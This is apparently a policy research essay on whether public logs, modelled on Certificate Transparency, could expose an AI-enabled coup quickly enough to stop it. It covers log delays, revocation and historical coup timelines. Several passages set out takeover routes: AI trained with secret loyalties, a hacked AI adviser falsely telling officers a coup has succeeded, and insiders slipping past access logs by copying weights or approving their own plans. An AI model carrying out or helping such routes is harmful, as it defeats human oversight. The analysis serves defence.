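# Can after-the-fact transparency catch a fast AI-assisted power grab in time?

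## What is after-the-fact transparency, and where does time enter?

After-the-fact transparency means making an action visible only after someone has taken it. Registers of political donations work this way. A donor needs no permission to give, but anyone can read about the gift later, which is supposed to keep donors honest. The best-known example on the internet is Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs that record web certificates so that people can find wrongly issued ones. The operator of an append-only log can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones.

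A similar log could cover advanced AI. Some people in AI companies and governments can use the most capable models, known as frontier models, with permissions that ordinary users lack. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how such a person might use that access to take over a state. It uses the term "AI-enabled coup" for cases where a person or small group relies on advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. A record of who used which model, and for what, might expose the attempt. But a seizure might succeed in days or hours, so the exposure could come too late. CT is a useful starting point because its engineers had to decide how long an action may stay invisible.

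### How a certificate becomes public

A certificate is a signed statement that ties a web domain to a cryptographic key. When a browser opens a site, the server presents its certificate, and the browser accepts it if it was signed by a certificate authority, a company that the browser trusts. An attacker who fails with one authority can try another, so a single careless or corrupt authority can give the attacker a working certificate for a bank's domain, which can then be used to impersonate the bank's site.

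*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how public logs should expose such certificates. The specification, also known as RFC 9162, was published in December 2021 as an Experimental document. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a critical blog post by an engineer who worked on possible improvements, is a better guide to how browsers and logs actually run the system. Both describe the same basic sequence.

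Suppose an authority issues a certificate for example.com to an impostor who does not own the domain. The authority first sends a log a precertificate, which holds the information the real certificate will hold. The log checks that the submission traces back to an authority it accepts, which keeps out floods of junk, and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), its signed promise to include the certificate. The authority puts the SCT inside the finished certificate and delivers it to the impostor, who can install it at once. A visitor's browser checks the signature on the SCT and opens the page. Issuance takes seconds, and up to this point the owner of example.com has had no log entry to check.

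Each log has a maximum merge delay (MMD), the longest its operator may take to publish an entry after promising to include it. Chrome, Google's browser, requires an MMD of no more than 24 hours, according to Educated Guesswork. In *Maximum Merge Delay*, Joyce (2018) told the CT policy mailing list that the earlier standard was not entirely consistent about what must happen in that time. RFC 9162 requires the log to add the entry to its Merkle tree, calculate the tree's root and sign that root within the MMD.

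A Merkle tree makes the log append-only. The log computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each entry. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single fingerprint, the root, stands for the whole collection. Changing any old entry changes the root, so once a root has been signed, the log's operator cannot change the entries it covers without detection. A checker can confirm that today's log contains all of yesterday's without reading the whole log. For a log of *n* entries, the proof takes at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 31 for a billion entries. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers.

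Once the entry is in the published tree, it can be found by a monitor, a program that fetches new entries and looks for particular domain names. If the owner of example.com uses one, it reports a certificate that the owner never ordered. The owner can then ask the authority to revoke the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority altogether. The specification does not set how often a monitor should check for new entries, and it leaves the owner's response out of scope.

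So the impostor's certificate worked before anyone could read its entry in the log. Laurie and colleagues say such unseen use can last at most twice the MMD, because the signed root a log gives a monitor may itself be up to one MMD old. Under Chrome's limit, that is 48 hours. A log that behaves correctly can add no more delay than this, but the figure doesn't include the time people took in real cases.

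The designers knowingly accepted the gap. Under a stricter design, browsers would require proof that the entry was already in the tree. Educated Guesswork calculates that if a log signed one tree a day, a site would then wait 12 hours on average for its certificate, and 24 at worst, which would be an emergency for a live site whose certificate had just expired. The SCT removed the wait by replacing the proof with a promise, so browsers have to trust the logs. A corrupt authority working with corrupt logs could issue a certificate that never appears in public, and could date it so that it always looked recent. At the end of 2023, Chrome required SCTs from two logs, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days, which makes such collusion harder. Chrome also checked a small sample of connections against Google's own records, but such a check catches the cheating only after a browser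 has accepted the certificate.

"The logs do not themselves prevent misissuance," Laurie and colleagues write in RFC 9162. They add that the logs do not detect it either, so domain owners have to look for it. A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) shows the browser that a log has committed to publishing the certificate. Laurie and colleagues infer from this that the owner's monitors have had some time to notice a problem, which seems too optimistic if the certificate is only two minutes old. They also concede that the monitors might not have checked, or that the certificate authority might have refused to revoke the certificate.

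### A log of access to frontier models

Laurie and colleagues remark in passing that their mechanism could log any form of data. In this report, an access log is a record of who used a frontier model with privileged access, when, and for what stated purpose. Privileged access means permissions that ordinary users lack, such as reduced safeguards, very large amounts of computing power ("compute"), or access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

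Such access is already part of how AI companies work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's primer on the models that companies run internally, lists privileged access, by staff or by AI systems themselves, among the features that set internal use apart. It also notes that internal systems may run under weaker safety constraints than public ones and may have permission to modify code. Companies are more cautious about giving outsiders access. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Model access for third parties*, singles out "helpful-only" models, which developers train to be useful without training them to refuse requests, as ones that companies do not share freely. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* discusses an American framework under which developers also give the government access to models for up to thirty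 days before release. The White House intends to keep that framework secret.

An entry could record who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, which Forethought wants other parties to know. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), which is concerned with hidden tampering, proposes that developers record who approved a model's deployment, what testing took place, and how the model should behave. In an invented example, an entry combining these might state that a named engineer, with the approval of two named managers, ran a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests on 4,000 chips for six hours on a Tuesday night to measure its hacking ability.

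Anyone may download a CT log, and operators are not supposed to attach conditions. An access log could hardly be that open, because it would expose a company's research to competitors and might expose its defences to attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more generally that public transparency alone is not enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Forethought would give the full information to trusted outsiders and publish redacted versions. Its list of readers includes a significant number of the company's own employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as auditors and government AI safety institutes. Including legislators is important because a head of state is one of the people Forethought fears might stage the coup.

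AI companies already train models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor activity in real time. Forethought recommends that they also log use and review it later, because a single session may not reveal a plot. Some of the work leading up to a coup shades into legal activity such as lobbying. Some of it looks like defensive work, since a person has to find a weakness in a computer system before either patching or exploiting it. A pattern may be visible only across many sessions, and only to a reviewer who knows the user's job. In AI research, a legitimate experiment and an attempt at sabotage can involve the same request. Forethought suggests that companies could allow these doubtful uses by default, log them, and later check them against the user's official duties, with deeper review for projects that use a lot of compute.

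Refusing every ambiguous request would cripple ordinary research, and a later review can draw on context that a filter lacks. But an access log would lack the enforcement that helps Certificate Transparency work. Browsers that enforce it reject any certificate without a signed certificate timestamp, so an authority that skips the log will struggle to sell its certificates. An AI model will run without a log entry unless the developer confines the unguarded versions to an interface that records every use, which is one option Forethought lists. Senior executives are the insiders most able to demand a way round such an interface, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and requiring several people to authorise sensitive changes.

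No frontier developer appears to publish an access log of this kind as of October 2026. Companies may keep detailed records internally, but the information outsiders get, or would get under current proposals, is much less detailed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no standard procedure for public reporting on internally deployed models. It proposes that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, their seniority and any tiers of restriction, but does not include this among its four priority disclosures. It would have developers report after any significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a brief description of what models have done during a reporting period. California's SB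 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act provides for confidential quarterly summaries. None of these documents would show that a particular person had run a particular model the night before.

### Where the time goes

Between a misuse and its undoing there are four delays. The table sets the certificate beside the frontier model.

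| Delay | Wrongly issued certificate | Misused frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication: until others can read the entry | Up to twice the MMD | Whatever the rules allow, from seconds to months |
| Noticing: until a reader picks the entry out | Depends on how often the owner's monitor looks | Depends on how many entries reviewers face and how odd this one looks |
| Confirmation: until the reader knows that the action was illegitimate | The owner finds out whether anyone on its side ordered the certificate | Reviewers compare the use with the person's duties, perhaps over many sessions |
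| Response: until a countermeasure takes effect | The authority revokes and browsers stop accepting the certificate | Someone with the power to do so cuts off access or blocks the next step |

Detection latency is the time from an action to the moment someone able to respond recognises it as illegitimate. It consists of the time taken by publication, noticing and confirmation. If a junior analyst is certain of what she has seen but cannot get anyone with authority to listen, the action does not yet count as detected. Response time runs from recognition until a countermeasure takes effect, which may be well after someone orders it.

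An access log would probably compare worst with CT on confirmation. A domain's owner can confirm that a certificate is unauthorized because the owner knows whether it ordered one. A reviewer looking at a six-hour run on 4,000 chips has no such knowledge and must judge the run's purpose, for which the person under review will have supplied an innocent explanation. Forethought wants later review because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, but this also implies that recognition can be slow, since those sessions have to take place first.

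Exposure can stop a seizure of power only if recognition and response both come before the action window closes. This window runs from the first step that leaves a log entry to the point at which the seizure can no longer be reversed. Planning that happens off the log doesn't count towards it, so its length depends partly on what the log covers. For example, an insider might train an AI system to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. If the log covers training runs, the window opens when the insider trains the model, which could be long before any army or ministry adopts it. If the log covers only the use of finished models, the window opens much later. Reviewers may also miss the early entries, and if they recognise a plan only at its fifth step, part of the window has already passed. The length of the window will also differ greatly between routes to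 power.

### Deterring an attempt and stopping one

A log might deter someone from misusing a model, or it might lead someone to stop an attempt that has already begun. Deterrence depends on how much the person expects exposure to harm them, and exposure can harm them even if it comes late. Stopping an attempt requires people to act within the action window, whatever the plotter believed beforehand.

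In Certificate Transparency (CT), the same log, read after the same delay, can deter a certificate authority but not an impostor. The authority wants to stay in business, and browser makers can ruin it by withdrawing their trust, so it has reason to fear a log entry that somebody reads three weeks late. An impostor who needs the bank's certificate for one afternoon has no such reason, because the impostor will have finished using it by the time the monitor reports.

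With AI, too, whether transparency deters someone may depend on the person. Forethought suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find an easy opening, so even removable safeguards should prevent many attempts. That claim is about safeguards in general, but if it is right, an access log could discourage some people without being fast enough to catch a determined one. A log could also fail to deter someone who is sure of winning and still give others the warning they need to intervene. Whether a log deters plotters and whether it lets others intervene in time therefore require separate evidence.

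## How long does it take to expose and disable a bad certificate?

Older logs may take a day to publish an entry, while a log that follows Chrome's newest rules has one minute. But publication was never the slowest step. In a well-documented case from 2025, an unauthorised certificate stayed valid for 102 days, and the log's permitted delay could account for at most two of them. For most of the remaining time, the entry was public but nobody outside the authority that had issued the certificate acted on it. Once the right people knew, cancelling the certificate took less than a day.

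### From a day to a minute

The logs that browsers rely on follow either RFC 6962, the original 2013 specification, or a newer design called static-ct-api, rather than RFC 9162. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), a post by the owner of a commercial monitoring service, calls RFC 9162 "dead-on-arrival", partly because it broke compatibility with everything already in use. In both designs in use, the log gives the certificate authority an SCT, but they differ in what the log has done by then.

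An RFC 6962 log may not yet have added the entry to its tree. The maximum merge delay (MMD), the time a log has to add an entry it has accepted, is customarily 24 hours. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports multiple incidents in which important logs missed this deadline. Aas heads Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs. A browser maker can stop trusting a log that misses the deadline, but someone has to deal with the incident first. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google's engineers aim to respond to problems with a log within 24 hours.

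Even a log that published certificates on time could be slow to read. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, and it kept its older logs in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each. Programs that tried to copy a whole log sometimes overloaded the database. When operators limited the rate of requests to prevent this, monitors could read the entries only slowly, and Aas concedes that this made CT less useful for catching bad certificates quickly.

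Filippo Valsorda, an engineer, proposed the newer design in 2023. A static-ct-api log briefly collects submissions into a batch, adds the batch to the Merkle tree, and only then returns the SCTs. Each SCT also records the entry's position in the tree. The log has therefore normally added the entry before the authority can finish the certificate, whereas an older log would only have promised to add it. Because the batches are small and frequent, the authority faces only what Aas calls "a small latency increase", not the long wait that CT's designers wanted to avoid. The log is also easier to read because it stores its entries in fixed files of 256, which ordinary file storage and caches can serve without a database.

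Google began taking applications from static-ct-api logs on 1 April 2025, if their maximum merge delay (MMD) was one minute or less (DeBlasio, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, 2025). An earlier plan, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, had set the limit at ten seconds. DeBlasio, who works on CT for Chrome, was asked why the limit was not zero. He answered that a log could assign an entry its position before publishing it, and that caches can delay what readers see even after publication. Laurie and colleagues' rule is that a certificate can be used unseen for up to twice the MMD, so reducing the MMD from 24 hours to one minute cuts the worst case from 48 hours to two minutes.

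Chrome at first required at least one SCT from an older RFC 6962 log, even for certificates recorded in the new logs, in case the new software failed and because some monitors could not yet read the new format. In November 2025, DeBlasio proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop this condition. Three operators already had new-style logs in Chrome, and many large monitors' operators said they could read the new format. Authorities would be able to do without an older log safely from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Google seems to have adopted the proposal. By June 2026, its *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* no longer listed the condition, although Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, still contained the check behind a switch. By then, Let's Encrypt had closed its older logs to new entries, a step McPherrin (2025) announced in December in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*.

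All of this permits fast logs but does not require them. According to agwa.name's post, almost half of the logs for certificates that expire in the first half of 2027 use static-ct-api. An authority that wanted to delay exposure could still get its SCTs from older logs with 24-hour limits, and Chrome would accept the certificate. The worst case under the rules is therefore still 48 hours, although a certificate that goes to at least one new-style log will usually be public within a minute. Google (2026) has also scheduled a 2027 launch for the first public certificates that carry their own proof of logging.

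### DigiNotar, before there were logs

The case that led to CT shows how long it took to expose a bad certificate without it. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. One of them, dated 10 July, covered Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in later that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. Google had no list of issued certificates to check.

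One of the victims, a man in Iran, exposed the certificate at the end of August by asking on a Google help forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. Chrome had a built-in record of the keys that Google's sites used, so it rejected the certificate, which most other browsers would have accepted. DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, 50 days after the attackers issued it. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the certificate, nearly all in Iran. Whoever held it could have read those people's mail for weeks.

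With CT, Google could have found the certificate in a log within a day or two, provided that it was looking.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was not looking in the right place when something similar happened to it. Millions of devices use its free service at the address 1.1.1.1 to translate domain names into the numeric addresses of websites. Devices that connect over an encrypted channel check a certificate for 1.1.1.1, much as a browser checks one for a bank. An impostor with such a certificate could pose as the service and see which sites people visit, or send them to fake ones.

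Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when each became valid and when Fina revoked it. Fina said its staff had made an error entering the addresses while testing their systems.

Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes, four of them within five minutes. Another four stayed valid for between 19 and 42 days, and Fina revoked three of these on the same morning in November 2024. Somebody at Fina had evidently noticed a problem, but Cloudflare did not hear of it, and Fina later issued more. The remaining three were still valid when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described them on a public mailing list on 3 September 2025. At least one of the twelve was valid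 on about 144 days.

The table shows how much of the delay an older log could account for in the three certificates that outsiders exposed. The estimates are based on the log using all the time it was allowed, so they may overstate its share of the delay.

| Valid from | Time until revocation | Share that a 24-hour MMD could explain | Share if unseen use lasted twice the MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2025 | 102 days 7 hours | 1% | 2% |
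| 18 July 2025 | 47 days 23 hours | 2% | 4% |
| 26 August 2025 | 8 days 23 hours | 11% | 22% |

With a one-minute MMD, the log's share would be below 0.01% in every row. The MMD matters more for the August certificate only because outsiders happened to expose all three certificates within days of its issue. If they had noticed it within an hour, a 24-hour publication delay would have been decisive. Faster logs therefore help those who already watch closely, which Cloudflare did not do in 2025.

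Someone pointed out the certificates on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, early on 1 September. Two people then reported them to Cloudflare through its channel for security flaws, on 2 and 3 September, but Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. The company noticed the message on the mailing list at 10:59 UTC on 3 September and declared an incident 69 minutes later. By then, almost 55 hours had passed since the Hacker News post, longer than the worst publication delay under the older logs. During that time the evidence was public, but Cloudflare, which could have confirmed it, had not recognised it. For the oldest of the three certificates, detection latency was 101 days and 13 hours.

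Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to deceive people. An attacker would have needed a matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Microsoft and an EU trust service included Fina in their lists of trusted authorities, but the default lists of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not, so few ordinary browsers outside Microsoft's would have accepted the certificates. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare also could not have seen an attacker who sat between a user and its servers. The lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring because the mistake looks like careless testing, but Cloudflare would have had the same logs and blind spots in a real attack.

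Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Most of the programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require an SCT, so the certificates would have worked for them without being logged, but Fina logged them anyway. Cloudflare wants such programs to start requiring SCTs. Some authorities now have to log certificates whether or not the software requires it. DigiCert (2026) announced that from 1 June it would log every public certificate, including test certificates, and cited the rules Chrome sets for authorities it trusts. Those rules would not have applied to Fina, which Chrome did not trust.

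Fina's public record contained other suspicious entries. Within a day or so of Zhang's report, other members of the mailing list shared a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and found several for addresses on private networks and for domain names that contained spaces. One member said that listing all of Fina's errors would take a long time. Any monitor could have flagged a domain name with a space in it, but apparently no one had searched Fina's certificates for such errors until the scandal gave them a reason to.

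### Why Cloudflare missed them

Cloudflare runs CT logs and offers a monitoring service that e-mails customers when a new certificate appears for one of their domains, but this did not protect its own address. It gives three reasons. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Its filters could not reliably separate suspicious certificates from routine ones, and there were too many routine ones for staff to review by hand. And because the alerts were noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

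The missing alert for numeric addresses was a bug. The noise is a harder problem because it grows with legitimate activity. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti describe the same problem among Cloudflare's customers. One customer received so many messages about normal renewals that they turned off the alerts for all their sites, and admitted that they had already stopped reading them.

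Cloudflare has since changed the service so that it no longer sends alerts about certificates that Cloudflare itself ordered. The monitor first detects a precertificate, which Cloudflare's ordering system never receives, so the ordering system could not immediately confirm that the precertificate belonged to a real order. Cloudflare now matches the records by public key, which it generates before placing an order and which stays the same throughout. The ordering system stores a hash of that key at the start, and the monitor sends no alert when it finds an entry with the same hash. Certificates whose keys Cloudflare did not generate still trigger an e-mail.

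The service covers more than 650,000 customer domains. Its alerts still arrive only by e-mail, though Yang and Nakarikanti plan to add channels that would page an on-duty engineer. They do not mention numeric addresses, so it is unclear from their account whether the service would now alert customers to a certificate like Fina's.

The filter works because Cloudflare records its actions before taking them, in a form that outsiders cannot imitate. Someone who steals a certificate for a bank's domain, for example, usually cannot write to the bank's own list of orders. An AI company could try something similar by registering planned work in advance and having reviewers look only at uses of a model that match no plan. This would reduce false alarms, but it would not catch an insider who has permission to register plans. In an AI-enabled coup, the insider may well be the person who approves the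 plans.

Running a certificate monitor is expensive because the logs receive so many new records, about 15 million a day in 2022. Domain owners who do not run their own depend on somebody else's, and those have missed certificates too. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues) summarises earlier experiments with 6,000 randomly chosen domains and several popular monitors. None of the monitors returned the complete set of certificates for every domain, and between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing from the results.

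Sun and colleagues then built a program to check the monitors. It queries several of them about the same domain, combines the results into a reference set, and looks for certificates that one monitor failed to return. In a 52-day trial of six monitors in early 2020, it found 14 potential faults in their design or software. One search service was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". A browser treats that as the ordinary address, but the certificate would not have appeared when Facebook's staff searched for the name in lowercase.

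The results are old, and Sun and colleagues told the operators about the faults, so today's monitors may no longer miss half of the certificates. The method also can't count certificates that every monitor missed, because they would be absent from the reference set too. But the study does show that even when a log is correct and punctual, the person who needs an entry may not see it, so the MMD doesn't limit how long that person might take to find it.

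### Revocation

Certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its Baseline Requirements give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that someone has stolen the certificate's private key, or that its check of the owner's control over a domain or address was unreliable. For many lesser faults the limit is five days. Both periods start when the authority obtains the evidence, however old the certificate is.

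Fina met the deadline if it is counted from Cloudflare's notice. Cloudflare wrote to Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 UTC on 3 September and to Fina again that evening. At 21:27 Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates through its own quick-revocation mechanism. Fina revoked the three certificates between 06:13 and 06:33 the next morning, about 18 hours after the notice, but didn't reply to Cloudflare until after midday. It also recorded the wrong reason for the revocations, using a code for sites that have ceased operating, which would make them look routine to anyone who came across them later.

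We can use these times to estimate roughly what perfect monitoring would have achieved. If Cloudflare had recognised each certificate within an hour of issue, and Microsoft and Fina had then reacted as quickly as they did in September, Microsoft would have started blocking it about ten hours after issue and Fina would have revoked it after about nineteen. That is much faster than 102 days, but an attacker would still have had about ten hours before the blocking began, even with everyone involved behaving well and an unusually clear-cut violation.

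After an authority revokes a certificate, browsers still need a way to check that it has been revoked. The oldest method is a certificate revocation list, a signed file listing the serial numbers of certificates the authority has cancelled. These lists can be large, so browser makers were reluctant to make users wait for one to download before a page opened. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was meant to avoid this by letting the browser ask the authority about a single certificate. But the request reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting, and the authority's server may be slow or offline. Browsers generally opened the page anyway if no answer came. An attacker needs to intercept a victim's connection to use a false certificate, and can then block the OCSP request too.

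OCSP is in decline. The CA/Browser Forum made support for it optional for certificate authorities in 2024, and Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. DeBlasio, in *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (2026), expects OCSP to decline further.

Browser makers have moved towards collecting revocations themselves and sending them to every user in advance. An attacker then gains nothing by blocking a revocation query during the attack, because the browser doesn't send one. Google does this for Chrome with CRLSets, compact lists that cover only selected revocations, with emergencies among the priorities. Mozilla's system for Firefox, CRLite, covers more. It takes the certificates found in CT logs, works out which of them their authorities have revoked, and compresses the result into a regularly updated file small enough for each browser to store and check locally. A revocation should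 reach a connected browser within a day or so, in addition to the time the authority took to revoke the certificate.

Both systems fail for software that does not receive the updates. Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list of logs is 70 days out of date, because it might reject good certificates from newer logs missing from the list. Many programs that use certificates are not browsers. In the Fina case, the users at risk depended largely on Microsoft's list, and Cloudflare advised administrators to check their machines even after the revocation, because revocation across a whole system is not "instantaneous and automatic".

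Cancelling an AI user's access may be simpler than disabling a bad certificate, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off an account in one place, without having to inform billions of browsers. But if the insider has copied the weights, closing the account won't stop the copy from running on other machines.

### Expiry

Every certificate has an expiry date, and software rejects it after that date even if no one has noticed anything wrong. Browser makers have pushed for shorter lifetimes partly for this reason. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026. Certificates issued since 15 March may last no more than 200 days (DeBlasio, *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, 2026). The limit will fall to 47 days by 2029.

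Each of Fina's certificates was valid for a year. Under the present 200-day limit, all three that Zhang reported would still have been valid on the day of the report. Under a 47-day limit, the one from May would have expired on 10 July and the one from 18 July on the morning of 3 September, less than four hours before Cloudflare picked up the report. Only the certificate from late August would have needed revoking. The shorter limit would have helped an owner whose monitoring had failed more than any change to the logs would have.

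Shorter lifetimes also make monitoring harder, because they multiply the routine log entries that can hide a bad one. A site that renews every 47 days needs about eight certificates a year, where one used to be enough. Yang and Nakarikanti cite the coming increase in renewals as one reason alerts needed filtering. Expiry doesn't help if the attacker can obtain a replacement, as DigiNotar's attackers could while they controlled its keys.

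An AI company could limit privileged access in the same way, so that each permission expires unless somebody renews it. This would work even if nobody read the access log. But a 47-day limit helps only against an attacker who needs more than 47 days. To stop a seizure of power that takes hours, permissions would have to expire within hours.

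## How quickly could someone seize power with AI?

In several well-known coups, the plotters removed the people in charge and took their place within a day or two. Preparation took longer, sometimes many months. AI could shorten both the preparation and the takeover, but probably not equally, and an access log is much more useful if preparation stays long. Reviewers with months of entries to compare might work out what someone is planning, but they have almost no chance if the first entry appears on the morning of the coup.

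### How long coups have taken

None of the main lists of coups seems to record how long each coup took. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat a country's leader, and a successful one as an attempt after which the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It gives each attempt a date but describes no measure of its length. Colpus, a newer dataset introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021), adds information about who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. The Cline Center (2020) at the University of Illinois lists 943 events with their outcomes, the kind of people who started them and the fate of the leader. The descriptions of these two datasets don't mention duration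 either. Calendar dates can at best distinguish a coup that took one day from one that took three.

Two well-known books on the mechanics of coups don't fill the gap. *Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), a handbook first published in 1968, charts the lead time each team of plotters needs to reach its target, but this is planning advice. Time's article about the book, *How to Seize a Country*, says a miscalculation of "hours or minutes" can send the plotters to their execution. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) uses a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. Its aim is to explain why coups succeed or fail, according to Orbach's (2017) review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

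Individual coups give a better idea of the hours involved. In Portugal, rebel units moved after a radio station played an agreed song shortly after midnight on 25 April 1974, and the prime minister surrendered about eighteen hours later. In Myanmar, soldiers detained Aung San Suu Kyi and the president before dawn on 1 February 2021, and army television announced that morning that the commander-in-chief had taken power. Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on the morning of 26 July 2023, and officers announced his removal on television that night. The army's leadership backed them the next day, and the guard's commander declared himself head of state the day after that.

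South Korea's coup of 1979 took much longer to finish. President Park Chung Hee's intelligence chief shot him in October. In December, General Chun Doo Hwan, who ran a newly unified military security command, had the army's chief of staff arrested. The arrest gave Chun control of the army in one night, but he didn't become president until the following September.

All four of these coups succeeded, so they can't show how long a typical attempt lasts. Speed may have helped them succeed, since opponents who have only a few hours can't organise much. Powell and Thyne mention the Soviet plotters of 1991, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days and then lost. Evidence about preparation has a similar problem. Powell and Thyne leave out mere plots, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. When they checked earlier lists, they discarded 167 supposed coups because nobody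 had openly tried to take control. Their data therefore omits plots discovered early, and the known cases of preparation are mostly ones that stayed secret long enough for an attempt. The Cline Center does count thwarted conspiracies, but its count doesn't show when they began.

There may also still be time to stop a coup after its leaders have quickly seized power and announced it on television. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, so one that takes the palace in an afternoon and collapses by the end of the week counts as a failure. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the online version of their data still uses it.

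### What the plotters spend their time on

Much of the preparation for an ordinary coup is finding people who will join it. Luttwak writes that a sudden, overnight coup requires the plotters to agree beforehand on who will do what and who will get which job afterwards. Reaching those agreements takes a lot of talking, which a government can overhear. Nervous rulers therefore spy on their own forces, often through several rival agencies so that the spies can't safely join a plot. Luttwak counts five such agencies in Bashar al-Assad's Syria and about twelve under Yasser Arafat.

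The time plotters spend talking before a coup varies a great deal. The Portuguese officers began meeting in September 1973, at first over grievances about promotion, and launched their coup more than seven months later. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug* mentions Bolivia in 1952 and Iraq in 1963, where political parties built secret cells inside the armed forces before their coups. In Sudan in 2021, the army removed the prime minister only days after disaffected members of the transitional government organised protests calling for the army to intervene, though the officers may have been planning for much longer.

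Plotters rarely need to recruit most of the army. Time reports that 500 of Ghana's 10,000 soldiers (5%) overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, and that 3,500 of South Korea's 600,000 (about 0.6%) put Park in power. Singh's explanation, as Orbach summarises it, is that officers on both sides want to avoid a civil war, so most of them join whichever side they expect the others to join. If this is right, the last stage of a coup lasts until enough officers believe the outcome is settled. Orbach doubts that the theory applies widely, because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. He also thinks that a single television broadcast can no longer decide the outcome in a country with many channels and social media.

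AI could speed up this contest of expectations. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened. This message would arrive within seconds, while news of who was winning in Portugal took a day to spread, although the officers might not believe it.

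### Five routes and their timing

Forethought's other military routes need hardly any officers. They depend on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and most also depend on armies that have replaced many of their soldiers with machines. Forethought gives no timetable for any of its routes, so the times in the table are guesses based on what each route requires. They all assume that the necessary technology already exists.

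| Route | Likely preparation | Likely last step | What an access log might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure in military AI | Years, mostly in the open | Minutes to hours | Perhaps nothing |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Months to years | Minutes to hours | The training runs, if the log covers them |
| Hacking of military AI | Days to months | Minutes to hours | A search for software flaws |
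| Secret build-up of force | Months to years | Hours to weeks | Weapons design, but not manufacture |
| Gradual takeover by a head of state | Years | Hours to days | Many uses that each look ordinary |

In a flawed command structure, the army's machines give too much weight to one person's orders. Forethought thinks this could happen without any plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can cite that as a reason for the machines to obey. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when its commander insists that a doubtful order is legal, and an army that fears a war may deploy the machines before this is settled. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

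An access log is least useful against this route. The slow part is procurement, which officials carry out openly and for a legitimate purpose, perhaps under an earlier government. Someone who takes office afterwards might do nothing suspicious until the day they give the order. Forethought suggests that a leader might ask an AI adviser whether the machines are loyal enough for a coup, or use AI to write a justification that the machines would accept. Either would leave log entries if the leader used a logged model, but the earliest entry might appear only a few hours before the coup. The machines would still have to travel to their targets and hold them. If they were already stationed in the capital, this last step could take much less than Portugal's eighteen hours.

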